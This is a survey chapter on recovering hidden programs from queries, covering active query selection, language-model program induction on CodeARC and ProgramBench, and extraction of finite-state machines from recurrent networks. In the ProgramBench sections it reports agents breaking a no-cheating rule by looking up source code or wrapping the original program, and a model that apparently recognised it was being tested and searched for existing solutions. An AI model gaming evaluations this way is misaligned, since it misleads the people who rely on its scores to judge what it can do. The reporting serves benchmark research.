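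Comparing the two stopping rules shows that, for at least 13% of the four-step programs, the search could have reached the right answer from the queried examples but stopped earlier at a wrong program that also fitted. With crafted examples, the stopping rule makes a difference of only one point. So the queried examples guide the search about as well as crafted ones but rule out fewer wrong programs. Testing against random alternatives during training could cause this, though Huang and colleagues don't test that explanation. They suggest that tuning the query network more carefully might help.

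### Inputs that crash the program

An untrained query network constantly produces grids that make the hidden Karel program crash, for instance by sending the robot into a wall. Huang and colleagues changed the interpreter so that an impossible action leaves the grid unchanged and the program continues. They could do this because they ran the programs themselves. Someone querying a real device has to accept the crash as the result. A crash rules out every candidate program that would have run safely on that grid, but these synthesizers can't use that information because they accept only pairs of grids.

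Crashes also complicate the comparison with query by committee. Huang and colleagues took the synthesizer's most probable programs as the committee, drew 100 random grids and chose the one on which the committee produced the most distinct outputs. Without protection against crashes, this method did worse than random examples, which they had already filtered for crashes. A second version moved on to the next-best grid whenever the hidden program crashed. It did much better, though still not as well as the query network, and it needed about 20 extra runs of the hidden program on average to get five usable examples. The worst single step needed more than 350 extra runs.

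This is a good result for the query network, but the committee was crude because it counted distinct outputs and ignored how evenly they split the candidates. If 98 of 100 equally likely candidates agree and the other two each give a different output, there are three distinct outputs but only 0.16 bits of expected information. An even split between two outputs gives 1 bit.

### A language model as the source of candidates

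The Karel and list methods both need a small language and a large supply of programs in it. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, replace both with a language model that writes Python. The year before, *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) had proposed having a model generate solutions first and then choosing the question that splits them most evenly, on the hypothesis that models are better at writing solutions than at inventing good questions. Chan and Cotterell add a weight for each candidate, a stopping rule and an analysis of when the answer is right:

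1. A language model writes 64 test inputs. Two programs count as equivalent if they agree on all 64.
2. The model reads the known examples and writes 64 candidate programs. The method discards those that don't fit.
3. For each test input, the method groups the candidates by output and calculates the expected information gain. It then queries the input with the highest gain.
4. Candidates that predicted the wrong output drop out. If too few remain, the model writes a new batch with the longer list of examples in view.
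5. When one group of equivalent programs holds more than half of the total weight, the method returns a program from that group.

The weights correct for a bias in step 4. A model that has seen more examples writes different programs than it would have at the start. Each candidate's weight is therefore its probability under the original prompt divided by its probability under the current one. Chan and Cotterell found that equal weights, as in the 2025 method, required more examples with all six models they tested and did not significantly change accuracy.

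They also prove a limit on the number of queries. If the right group starts with a share p ≤ 1/2 of the weight and every answer carries at least γ bits, the exact version of the method stops after at most ⌊(1/γ) log₂(1/(2p))⌋ + 1 queries. For a share of 1/64 and one bit per answer, the limit is six queries. Reaching the right group still guarantees agreement only on the 64 test inputs. For a program with a prior probability of one in a thousand, the error rate on other inputs is at most about 15%, at 95% confidence.

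Chan and Cotterell tested the method on the 1,114 Python functions of CodeARC, with at most 30 examples per function. They used six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, small by late-2026 standards. The comparison below starts from one example per function. "Agent" is the benchmark's own baseline, a language model that chooses its own queries. "No queries" returns a program from the heaviest group in the first batch.

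| Model | Accuracy: no queries / random / information gain | Accuracy: agent | Examples used: random / information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 14.6% / 15.8% / 16.7% | 13.4% | 16.15 / 15.81 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 17.9% / 20.0% / 21.2% | 13.0% | 13.78 / 12.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.8% / 21.3% / 23.0% | 14.9% | 9.95 / 9.00 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 21.7% / 35.3% / 33.5% | 25.0% | 11.59 / 10.84 |
| Olmo3-7B | 15.9% / 24.3% / 24.1% | 6.3% | 7.13 / 5.90 |
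| Ministral-8B | 13.6% / 15.6% / 17.1% | 23.9% | 14.67 / 13.53 |

The method beats the agent with five of the six models. With ten starting examples, the largest gain was 22 percentage points and the best accuracy was 41.5%. Querying also improves accuracy beyond what sampling more programs achieves. When Chan and Cotterell drew 112 programs without queries, about as many as the full method uses, accuracy was still significantly lower with five models.

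The choice of query, however, hardly affects accuracy. Random queries from the same 64 inputs do about as well as the most informative ones and need roughly one more example per function. The effect is much smaller than the 12 to 16 points on Karel, probably for two reasons. First, the "random" inputs here come from a language model that was given ten examples of the function's use, so most are already sensible tests. Second, the main obstacle is that the right program is often missing from the candidates. In 13% to 49% of runs, depending on the model, no candidate fitted all the answers. Accuracy was still rising when Chan and Cotterell increased the number of candidates from 64 to 256.

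### Errors that better queries cannot fix

Suppose a box outputs "yes" for whole numbers from 700 to 1,000, except for 850. If the investigator's language contains only simple thresholds, a halving search will settle on a threshold of 700 after about ten queries without trying 850. Every threshold that still fits predicts "yes" for 850, so the expected information from querying it is zero, although the answer would show that no program in the language is correct.

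*Learning to Outgrow a Theory* (2026) proves a general version of this. An experimenter who always maximizes information gain can repeat one kind of experiment forever, growing more confident, and never perform the one that would expose a missing mechanism. As a remedy, the paper proposes making a specific change to the theory and choosing an experiment that separates the changed theory from everything the old one allows. In the threshold example, the changed theory would be "a threshold with one exception". That makes 850 worth querying, but no more than any other untested number, so finding the exception could still take hundreds of queries.

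*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) assumes that the model's predictions may be wrong by up to a set amount, and looks for queries that remain informative in the worst case. This protects only against errors within that limit, which someone has to choose.

According to *Sciduction* (2012), if the components in Jha and colleagues' malware method can't express the hidden program, the method either reports that no program fits or returns a wrong program that fits every example seen. The investigator gets a warning only in the first case. Random tests after the search offer some protection, since they don't depend on what the candidates predict. In the threshold example, 1,000 random draws would include the value 850 about 63% of the time.

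A wrong prior can lead the method to a wrong program even when the language can express the right one. Chan and Cotterell prove that the exact version of their method returns the wrong group precisely when some group with more initial weight than the right one fits every answer received. If the language model starts with 60% of its weight on a wrong group, the method stops before making any queries. The models were overconfident, with the heaviest group right far less often than its weight implied. Runs that returned a program had used only 2.3 to 2.7 examples on average, including the one they started with, and between 34% and 63% of all runs settled on a wrong program.

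Huang and colleagues' query network also has a prior, namely its training programs, and they too tested it only on hidden programs from the same sources.

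## Language models rebuilding hidden functions and whole programs

A language model that proposes programs, as in Chan and Cotterell's method, draws on the large amount of public code in its training data. When it proposes the right program, it may have inferred it from the black box's outputs or recognized a program it had seen before. Most of the results below involve a mix of the two.

### Hidden Python functions

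Wei and colleagues took the 1,114 functions in CodeARC from three public collections of programming exercises. The functions average under ten lines, and the longest has 74. A model starts with ten input-output pairs, whose inputs GPT-4o wrote, and can query the function until it has seen 30 pairs. It can also submit up to two programs to an automatic tester. If the tester finds a counterexample to the first, the model sees it with the outputs of the hidden function and the submitted program, and can then submit one correction.

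The tester's counterexamples give the model help that an outside investigator would lack. The tester receives both the hidden function and the candidate, and picks inputs to expose differences between them. Someone with only a binary could run it and the candidate on the same inputs, but couldn't use the hidden code to pick those inputs.

Wei and colleagues ran 18 models on two versions of the benchmark, one that kept each function's real name, such as *is_palindrome*, and one that named every function *solution*. OpenAI's o3-mini did best on both.

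| Model | Success with real names | Success without |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 59.5% | 52.7% |
| o1-mini | 53.2% | 47.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.8% | 41.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 39.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 38.6% | 26.7% |
| GPT-4o | 37.8% | 28.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.2% | 15.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.0% | 4.8% |

A model that sees a function's name can write the function from the name alone, then check it against the examples. Without the name, it has to infer what the function does from the examples. The weaker models depended on names much more. When the names were removed, o3-mini lost about a ninth of its successes, and Llama-3.2-3B lost more than half.

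The gap probably understates how much prior knowledge contributes, because a model can still use that knowledge when a function's name is removed. If a function returns true for "level" and false for "hello", the examples suggest a palindrome test almost as clearly as the name would. Wei and colleagues argue that leaving out natural-language descriptions keeps models from retrieving memorized solutions. It makes retrieval harder, but the exercises had been public for years, and a model could still recognize one from its outputs. This is a legitimate way to identify a function, and a human reverse engineer does it when spotting a familiar sorting routine. However, the scores may not carry over to a black box whose contents resemble nothing in public code.

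Fine-tuning results support the same conclusion. Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on records of GPT-4o querying functions and explaining its reasoning while it could see the hidden code. The smaller model's success rate rose from 19.3% to 25.3% with function names, but only from 13.7% to 15.0% without them. It seems to have learned more about using names than about inferring programs from outputs.

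The correction step, a second attempt after a counterexample, helped o3-mini more than its own queries did. Averaged over both versions, its first program passed the tester for 38.9% of functions and its final program for 56.1%. When Wei and colleagues allowed no pairs beyond the original ten, it still reached 51.3%, so the 20 extra queries added about five points.

It also left queries unused. Without names, o3-mini used an average of 16 of the 30 pairs allowed. Every run starts with ten pairs, so even if the successful runs made no queries, the failed runs averaged at most about 23. The failed runs therefore had an average of at least seven queries left, which o3-mini could have used to check its program.

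An error can reveal how a hidden function is implemented. In one run, the hidden function checked whether the items in a list were all different. The model's first program compared the items in pairs and fitted every example. The tester then supplied items that Python can't put in a set, and the hidden function raised an error but the model's program did not. The model inferred that the hidden function used a set, rewrote its program to use one, and passed. The pairwise program and the hidden function behave identically on ordinary lists, so only a bad input could reveal the difference.

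All 18 models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026. The comparison between named and unnamed functions is more likely to still hold than the percentages are.

### Choosing queries and receiving data

Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, tried to separate the benefit of choosing queries from the benefit of having more data. They used three types of black box:

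- 100 short programs that process lists of numbers
- 46 formal languages, which are rules for which strings are allowed, such as "some number of As followed by the same number of Bs"
- an equation from economics with hidden weights, which determines which of two baskets of goods is preferable

In the passive condition, GPT-4o received between 2 and 100 random examples and described the rule. In the active condition, it started with ten examples and had up to 50 rounds. In each round it could query the black box, check a prediction, or stop and give its answer.

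With passive data, GPT-4o stopped improving after about ten examples, and its answers were no better after 100. Geng and colleagues compared it with Bayesian inference, which assigns a probability to each rule in a fixed set and updates the probabilities with every example. The Bayesian programs kept improving as they received more examples, but they had an advantage because the set of rules always included the right one. GPT-4o did better than they did at the start on programs and formal languages, possibly because of its prior knowledge.

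When GPT-4o chose its own queries, its answers on all three types of box kept improving with more rounds. Geng and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit comes from testing and revising one's own hypothesis. Two further tests count against the alternative explanation that GPT-4o picked more informative inputs than chance would. The Bayesian programs didn't consistently do better with GPT-4o's queries than with random examples, and GPT-4o did worse when it received the queries and answers from an active run as a finished list than when it made the queries itself. Llama-3.3-70B likewise got little from GPT-4o's queries and more from its own. Geng and colleagues also cite psychology experiments in which people show the same pattern.

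The conditions also differed in that the model could write out an analysis every five queries during an active run, and the finished list left that analysis out. Part of the benefit of an active run may therefore come from reasoning for longer. In a comparison of prompts, querying without written analysis scored 43.4 on programs and 24.1 on formal languages, while adding free-form analysis raised the scores to 50.8 and 34.7. Asking the model to write its current hypothesis as a Python program helped slightly with the equations but cut the score on programs to 19.2, which counts against having the model work in code from the beginning.

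Geng and colleagues also had two people examine 20 bad failures from the passive condition for each type of box. For programs, GPT-4o's reconstruction was needlessly complicated in 17 of the 20. In one, the hidden program returned the third number in a list, but GPT-4o's reconstruction sorted the list first and then returned the third number. One of the examples it had received was the list 97, 53, 5, 33, 65, 62, 51, for which the box returned 5, whereas sorting first would have given 51.

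For the equations, 16 of the 20 failures came from neglecting the data. GPT-4o described how to fit the weights, then gave weights without fitting them. In the published example, its equation ranks the wrong basket higher in the first comparison. IReEn and the method of Chan and Cotterell run their candidates on the known examples, which would have caught both errors immediately.

For programs and languages, another version of GPT-4o compared each description with the true rule and gave it up to ten points. Half the points for programs were for simplicity, so a description could lose points for an unnecessary step that never changes an output. The scores therefore don't measure functional equivalence.

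Querying also helped less as the hidden program grew more complex, and it did not help on a fourth type of box, a board game with an unknown winning condition. Each query in the game required the model to set up a position and choose a move, and Geng and colleagues suspect that this was too many steps for GPT-4o to plan a useful test. Newer models may well manage it.

### Whole programs from an executable

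In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) moved from ten-line functions to complete programs. The benchmark, released in May 2026, contains 200 open-source programs. They range from small command-line utilities to the SQLite database, the video tool FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter. The median program has 8,635 lines of code and the largest has 2.7 million.

An agent, here a language model that can run commands in a terminal, receives the compiled program and its user documentation. It has to write source code, in any programming language, that builds a program with the same behavior. File permissions let the agent run the original but not read it, so it can't use a decompiler (a tool that turns machine code back into source code). The agent has no internet access.

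The documentation makes this easier than a pure black-box problem. A manual lists the commands and options, so the agent knows which inputs to try and often what each should do. This is privileged access that most software provides, but a neural network trained to steer a car has no manual.

Yang and colleagues graded the results with 248,853 hidden tests, with a median of 770 per program. Another agent, which could read the original source code, wrote the tests, tracking which lines had run and adding tests to reach the others. Each test compares visible effects, such as printed text, exit codes and files. Yang and colleagues removed tests that a dummy program could pass.

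The tests were written with access to the code, so they reach rare branches that random inputs would miss. On a sample of 100 programs, they ran 79.7% of the lines on average, compared with 56.8% for the developers' own tests. Coverage was lower for some of the largest programs. For FFmpeg it was 46.7%, so an agent could get more than half of that code wrong, or leave it out, without failing a test.

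At launch, none of the nine models passed every test for any program. Claude Opus 4.7 passed at least 95% of the tests on 3.0% of the programs, Opus 4.6 on 2.5% and Sonnet 4.6 on 1.6%. The other six models didn't reach 95% on any program.

The two measures can differ widely. An agent can fail 38 of 770 tests and still reach 95%. If a rebuilt program had a 99.9% chance of passing each test independently, it would pass all 770 only 46% of the time. In practice, failures are correlated, since one missing feature can cause dozens of them. Complete success is still clearly a severe standard, but it is also closer to what functional equivalence requires.

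The agents could take up to six hours and 1,000 steps per program, but in 98.1% of runs they chose to submit before reaching either limit. GPT 5.4 ran a median of 17 commands per program. In the four models that Yang and colleagues examined closely, 23% to 34% of actions probed the original program, which suggests that GPT 5.4 typically probed it about five times before submitting. In 39.5% of its runs, GPT 5.4 never changed a file after creating it.

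Stopping early can't fully explain the low scores. Sonnet 4.6 ran a median of 868 commands per program, compared with 157 for Opus 4.7, but did slightly worse. More queries help only if the agent investigates the right things and can implement what it learns.

### Scores after the launch

Less than a week after the score of zero, Lieret (2026) announced on 12 May that GPT-5.5 had fully solved a first program. At its highest reasoning setting, the model also did significantly better than Opus 4.7 on every measure.

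This result also bears on *Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, which argues that the benchmark can't be done. Yang and colleagues had anticipated part of this critique. They audited all 200 tasks and found no test that used an option missing from the documentation. They also argue that the agent can discover every tested behavior by running the same command on the original program.

GPT-5.5's success shows that at least one task is possible. For the others, "discoverable" means only that some input would reveal the behavior. An agent without the source code has to guess which combinations of options and inputs will reach an unusual branch, while the test writer could find that branch in the code. Even a very capable agent might therefore score below 100% on some programs, and the last few percent may depend more on luck in choosing inputs than on programming skill.

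ProgramBench scores reported for Claude Fable 5 may not measure that model's ability. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench, where a fallback means that a less capable model answers in Fable's place. The fallbacks may happen because rebuilding a program from its executable looks like preparation for a cyberattack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes closely related safeguards, which block searches for vulnerabilities in compiled binaries because attackers use such searches more than defenders do.

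### Inference or recall

Every program in ProgramBench comes from a public GitHub repository, and the median one has over 2,000 stars. Models have probably seen much of this code in training. A high score could therefore mean that the model inferred the program from its behavior, or that it recalled how the program works and used the executable to fill in the details. The difference matters for black-box agents such as neural policies and people, which have no published source code to recall.

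Press (2026), another member of the ProgramBench team, rejects the idea that the models had memorized the answers, because scores were close to zero at first and would have been higher if models could recite the programs. This is good evidence that the models tested at launch weren't reciting whole programs, but weaker evidence against partial recall, because those models passed a good share of the tests on many programs and remembered fragments could have contributed. Low scores at launch also don't settle the matter for later models, which may have learned from more recent data. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5, released in July, has a knowledge cutoff of May 2026, the month the benchmark appeared.

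Yang and colleagues tested more directly whether agents were recalling the original code by making them write in a different programming language. An agent copying remembered code should do worse under this rule. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 dropped noticeably, but the three GPT models each improved by 4.2%, and the rest barely changed.

The result is hard to interpret. A steady score doesn't rule out recall, because a model that remembers a program in Rust may be able to translate it into Python. A lower score doesn't prove recall either, because the rule may have forced the model into a language that suits the task less well. Yang and colleagues suggest the rule had the opposite effect on the GPT models, moving some runs into a language the models were better at. Agents chose Python in 36% of the ordinary runs and 51% of the restricted ones. The test shows little more than that the typical model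 didn't depend on copying text verbatim.

In another experiment, Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access but still told them that cheating was forbidden. Nine language-model judges read each run and voted on whether the agent had looked up the source code or submitted a wrapper that called the original program. A majority found a violation in 36% of tasks for Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Opus 4.6, 20% for Gemini 3 Flash and 1% for GPT 5 mini. Looking up source code accounted for 79–95% of the flagged runs.

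The exact rates are uncertain because the judges disagreed on 40–57% of tasks for the three stronger models. The rates also don't measure memory, since an agent that already remembered the code well would have less reason to search for it. The experiment does show that the source was easy to find and that agents often preferred finding it to inferring it, which is why Yang and colleagues block the internet in the main benchmark.

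Blocking internet access may not be enough to stop agents from gaming the test. Snorkel AI (2026), which runs a different software benchmark, says the ProgramBench team has since described agents doing so without it. On Snorkel's own benchmark, Claude Fable 5 showed signs of knowing that it was in a test in 49% of trials, and these signs tended to accompany a search for an existing solution. A high score from a recent model is hard to interpret without also reviewing what the agent did.

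The rebuilt code offers some evidence that the agents inferred the programs, or at least that they did not copy them. Agents chose the original language in exactly half of the runs. Their better solutions were much shorter than the originals and organized differently, which one would not expect from a model reproducing a remembered file.

A third source of success is prior knowledge of how a program behaves. Manuals, tutorials and forum posts describe what SQLite returns for thousands of queries. A model can know all of this without remembering any of SQLite's code, and it then needs to query the executable only about behavior it doesn't already know. Changing the programming language or cutting off the internet wouldn't remove this help. A cleaner test would use programs that have never been public and don't imitate familiar ones. I expect scores would fall on such a test, but the existing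 experiments give little indication of how far.

 

### The same behavior with a different design

Yang and colleagues compared the originals with the 207 rebuilt programs that passed at least 75% of their tests. The median rebuilt program had 1,173 lines of code and three files, compared with 3,068 lines and 15 files in the original. Most rebuilt programs had nearly all their code in one file or a few files at the top level, whereas the human developers had divided theirs into modules and folders.

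Solutions from the four models that Yang and colleagues examined also had between 10% and 29% as many functions as the originals, and the functions were longer, by 8% for GPT 5.4 and 62% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The solutions probably have less code partly because they do less, since a solution could be included in this comparison despite failing a quarter of its tests. Human developers also write code for purposes that the tests don't check, such as running quickly or making later changes easier.

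GPT-5.5's first complete success shows most clearly that a program's behavior doesn't determine its design. Lieret reports that the model solved the same task at two reasoning settings, once in C and once in Python, and that both programs passed every test. An investigator couldn't tell from the test results which program, if either, resembled the original internally.

How much this matters depends on what the investigator wants. Either version can predict the program's output, within the range of behavior the tests cover. But a rebuilt program may not help at all in finding out why the original developers separated two components, or which part of the original contains a security flaw. Yang and colleagues make the same distinction between their task and decompilation, which tries to recover the original implementation. A rebuilt program can also contain flaws that the original never had.

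A newcomer might still find 1,173 lines easier to read than 3,068, but long functions in a single file can be hard to follow. Yang and colleagues graded only behavior, so agents had no incentive to write tidy, well-named modules.

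## State machines extracted from recurrent networks

A finite-state machine is one of the simplest kinds of program. It reads a string one symbol at a time, remembers nothing except its current state, and accepts or rejects the string at the end. To describe one in full, it is enough to list its states, say which is the starting state and which are accepting, and give a table with the next state for every combination of state and symbol. This one accepts strings of a's and b's that contain an even number of a's:

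```
def accepts(string):
    even = True
    for symbol in string:
        if symbol == "a":
            even = not even
    return even
```

The state machine has two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", and anyone can work out by hand what it will do with a new string. That is much harder with the thousand-line files that language models wrote for ProgramBench.

A recurrent neural network also reads one symbol at a time and updates a state, but its hidden state is a list of numbers, often hundreds of them. If the network accepts or rejects strings, a finite-state machine is a natural program to look for inside it. An exact method can find one if someone can answer two kinds of question.

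### Angluin's algorithm

Angluin (1987), in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*, introduced the method, called L*. It uses two kinds of query. A membership query is an ordinary query to the box, with a yes-or-no output for whether it accepts a given string. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed machine is the right one, and the answer is either "yes" or a counterexample.

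L* keeps its results in an observation table. Each row stands for a prefix, each column for a suffix, and each cell records whether the box accepts the prefix followed by the suffix. Two prefixes with different rows must lead to different states, because the box accepts some suffix after one prefix but not after the other. Prefixes with identical rows may lead to the same state, and L* treats them as if they do until it finds a suffix that distinguishes them. The top part of the table holds the prefixes that represent states, and the bottom part holds the same prefixes with one more symbol added.

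For strings with an even number of a's, the algorithm runs like this:

1. The table starts with one column, the empty suffix. L* asks about the empty string (accepted), "a" (rejected) and "b" (accepted).
2. The row for "a" matches no row in the top part, so "a" represents a new state. L* moves it to the top and asks about its extensions, "aa" (accepted) and "ab" (rejected).
3. Every row in the bottom part now matches one in the top part. Such a table is *closed*, and L* can read a machine from it.
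4. L* proposes the machine in an equivalence query, and the answer is "yes".

| Prefix | Part of the table | Accepted | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | top | yes | even |
| a | top | no | odd |
| b | bottom | yes | even |
| aa | bottom | yes | even |
| ab | bottom | no | odd |

The transitions come from the extensions. For instance, the string "aa" has the same row as the empty string, so reading an "a" in the odd state leads back to the even state. The run took five membership queries and one equivalence query.

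This example never needs a counterexample, but a slightly harder one does. Suppose the box accepts strings in which the number of a's is a multiple of three. The first two steps give "a", "aa" and "ab" the same row, so L* proposes a two-state machine that rejects every string containing an "a". The equivalence query might return the counterexample "aaa". L* adds all its prefixes to the top part of the table, which now contains a contradiction. "a" and "aa" have the same row, but appending "a" to each gives "aa", which the box rejects, and "aaa", which it accepts, so "a" and "aa" can't lead to the same state. L* adds "a" as a second column, which separates the two rows, and the next machine has the correct three states.

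Each counterexample forces at least one new state, so learning a machine with n states takes at most n equivalence queries. The number of membership queries grows polynomially with n and the length of the longest counterexample. Mayr (2019), in *Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks as a Method for Black Box Explainability*, contrasts this with learning from a fixed list of strings, where finding the smallest machine that fits is NP-complete. Letting the learner choose its inputs makes the problem tractable, but only if something can answer the equivalence queries.

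### Random tests in place of equivalence queries

An investigator can answer a membership query by feeding the string to the neural network and reading off the classification. The network can't answer equivalence queries, because its output doesn't show whether a proposed machine agrees with it on every string.

Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, describes a substitute, which is to test each proposed machine on random strings and stop when one passes. The tests get longer with each new machine, and the standard number of samples for the i-th test is

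(1/e) × (ln(1/d) + i ln 2)

where e is the largest acceptable rate of disagreement and d is the acceptable risk of exceeding it. For a machine that is wrong more often than e, the chance of passing on r samples is below exp(−er), which the formula makes equal to d/2^i. The risks for successive rounds are then d/2, d/4, d/8 and so on, and they add up to no more than d however many machines L* proposes. For e = 0.01 and d = 0.05, the first test takes about 369 samples and the tenth about 993.

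Mayr and Yovine (2018), in *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks*, applied the L* algorithm to neural networks without looking inside them. A network's behavior may not correspond to any finite-state machine, in which case L* can go on adding states forever. They therefore limited the number of states or the length of the queries, and returned the last machine proposed when L* reached the limit.

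Although that machine has just failed a test, the number of disagreements can be used to bound its true rate of disagreement. Suppose e and d are both 0.05 and the tenth test finds three disagreements in 199 strings. A formula in Mayr's thesis, which extends the 2018 work, gives an upper bound of about 8.7% at 95% confidence. This is conservative, since an exact binomial calculation for the same numbers gives just under 4%.

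Mayr tried the method on several LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network. For a network that had perfectly learned to accept the empty string and strings ending in "a", all 100 runs recovered the right machine. Another network had learned its task badly and misclassified 43% of test strings. With a limit of ten states, 20 runs on this network produced six different machines of 11 to 13 states (the algorithm checks the limit only after building a machine). All of them disagreed with the network on less than 5% of strings, so the method described what the network had learned rather than what it was supposed to learn. The method did worse on a third network, where 20 runs produced 11 different machines with 4 to 27 states, and none met the target of less than 5% disagreement.

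All 20 runs used the same network and differed only in their random test strings. But a reader who saw the 4-state machine would get a very different idea of the network from a reader who saw the 27-state machine.

The last experiment used sequences of actions on a shopping website. The network made one mistake in 16,000 test sequences. However, it accepted a sequence in which the customer puts a product in the cart, empties it, looks at more products and then buys. The machine that Mayr prints rejects this sequence, as do most of the others extracted from the same network. Mayr presents this as an example of extraction exposing a flaw. Comparing the machine with the network did expose it, but anyone who read only the machine would have concluded that the network rejects purchases from an empty cart.

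### Counterexamples from the hidden states

Random tests find common disagreements between the extracted automaton and the network quickly, but rare ones slowly or never. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, replaced random tests with a search through the network's hidden states. The method needs privileged access because it has to record the hidden state after every symbol.

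The idea is to sort the hidden states into groups and treat each group as one state of a second, rougher machine. The method compares this machine with the one that L* proposes:

1. At the start, all hidden states belong to one group.
2. The search runs strings through the network and the proposed machine side by side, one symbol at a time, and notes which state of the machine goes with each group.
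3. If the network and the machine classify a string differently, that string is a counterexample.
4. If one group turns out to go with two different states of the machine, something is wrong with either the group or the machine. The search finds a suffix that the machine treats differently from those two states, adds it to the strings that led there, and runs the results through the network.
5. If the machine has misclassified one of them, the search returns it as a counterexample. Otherwise the group contains hidden states that the network itself treats differently, so a classifier splits the group and the search starts again.

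The method checks every counterexample against the network before passing it to L*, so none of them are false. Extraction stops when the two machines agree, but both could still be wrong about the network in the same way, and Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantee against this.

The method recovered the right machine for each of seven small, common benchmark languages in under two seconds. Weiss and colleagues also trained 54 networks on random machines with five or ten states and gave the method 30 seconds for each network. In 36 cases, it produced a machine for exactly the language the network had been trained on.

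For the comparison with random testing, Weiss and colleagues chose the language of balanced parentheses mixed with the letters a to z. A string belongs to the language if every opening parenthesis has a matching closing one. No finite-state machine can recognize the whole language, because it would have to count open parentheses without limit, but one can classify strings correctly up to a fixed nesting depth. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM and a GRU (a similar but simpler design) until both networks classified all of the roughly 44,700 training strings correctly. Each method then had 400 seconds per network.

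| | GRU, hidden states | GRU, random tests | LSTM, hidden states | LSTM, random tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the network on training strings | 99.98% | 87.12% | 99.98% | 94.19% |
| Deepest nesting handled correctly | 8 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| Counterexamples found | 10 | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Longest time for one counterexample | 10.7 s | 32.6 s | 14.0 s | 231.5 s |

At first, each new counterexample let L* learn one more level of nesting. The hidden-state search found short counterexamples, such as "((()))", within a few seconds. Random testing took nearly four minutes to find its third counterexample for the LSTM, a string of 24 characters, most of them irrelevant letters. With 28 symbols, the chance that a random string of four characters is "(())" is one in 614,656.

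The test strings were poorly suited to this language, though. To train the networks, Weiss and colleagues had written a generator of nested parentheses, and a random tester that used it would surely have got past depth 3. An investigator who doesn't know what a black box does may not think to write such a generator, so the hidden-state search does have an advantage. But that advantage would probably be smaller against a well-designed black-box test.

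One of the GRU's counterexamples was a string with *unbalanced* parentheses that the network accepted, even though it had classified all its training strings correctly, including thousands of unbalanced ones. This error would have been hard to find even with the generator, and the random tests found none like it.

A network trained to recognize simple email addresses scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but within seconds the search for counterexamples found that it accepted "25.net" and "5x.nem", which contain no @ sign. In 400 seconds, random testing found no counterexample beyond the one that Weiss and colleagues had supplied. The search didn't produce a usable program either. After about three minutes, L* proposed a machine with 134 states whose accuracy on the training strings was little better than chance.

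In another case, a network trained to recognize short lists in the JSON data format led to a machine with 441 states, although a handful is enough for the task. The machine agreed with the network on every training string and every random string tested. Its size came from the network's mistakes, such as accepting some lists with no closing bracket. L* adds a state only when some input requires it, so a large machine is evidence of complicated behavior in the network. In an extended version of the work, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2024) describe unexpectedly large machines as a sign that the network has failed to learn the intended rule. Few people would learn much more than that from reading this machine's table, which has 3,528 entries for its 441 states and eight symbols.

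### The combination lock

Some small machines are impractical to recover with any method that relies on queries. Suppose a box accepts only one string, a 20-digit binary code. As a finite-state machine, it needs only 22 states, 21 to count the correct digits so far (0 to 20) and one for failure. To distinguish it from a box that accepts nothing, an investigator has to find the code. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible codes, and each rejected string eliminates only one. Finding the code therefore takes about a million queries in the worst case and, for a random code, about half that on average. Knowing that the machine has at most 22 states doesn't help, because that is true whatever the code is.

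The idea goes back to Edward Moore's *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), which Maler and Mens place at the start of the work that led to L*. Angluin's 1988 paper proves a version of it by imagining an opponent who hasn't chosen a code and answers "no" to every string until only one remains. Those answers are all consistent with the last string having been the code from the start, so any strategy must try at least 2^n − 1 strings of length n in the worst case.

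L* has no special way to find the one 20-bit code that the target machine accepts. It queries the empty string, "0" and "1", all of which are rejected, and proposes a one-state machine that rejects everything. The only counterexample is the code itself. If the teacher supplies it, L* easily works out the rest of the machine, so the algorithm's efficiency depends on the teacher doing the search. If 369 random strings of length 20 replace the teacher, the chance that one of them is the code is about 0.04%.

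More access could solve the problem. If the box showed after each digit whether the string so far was correct, 20 queries would be enough. A recurrent network that worked like the lock would have to carry this information in its hidden states in some form. But the search used by Weiss and colleagues wouldn't find it unaided. Starting with one group of hidden states and a one-state machine, the search would find no conflict between them and accept the machine at once. Weiss and colleagues prevent this by supplying one accepted and one rejected string at the start, but for the lock the accepted string is the code.

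### Transformers and language-model agents

Most language models today are transformers, which look back over all the earlier symbols instead of carrying one hidden state forward, so a method like that of Weiss and colleagues has no obvious state to partition. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) got around this by training a recurrent model to imitate the transformer and extracting a machine from the imitation. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) objects that the extracted machine describes the imitation rather than the transformer. It also argues that the recurrent model is unnecessary, because a transformer that recognizes a regular language (one that some finite-state machine recognizes) must simulate a state internally.

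Black-box methods don't have this difficulty. In *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, da Silva and Yovine (2026) extracted grammars from a transformer using only its yes-or-no decisions. These grammars can express nesting to any depth, as balanced parentheses require. They adapted an earlier method, replacing its search of a recurrent network's hidden states with random tests and using the same sample-size formula as above. On 15 test grammars, the adapted method needed between 1,062 and 4,873 membership queries per grammar.

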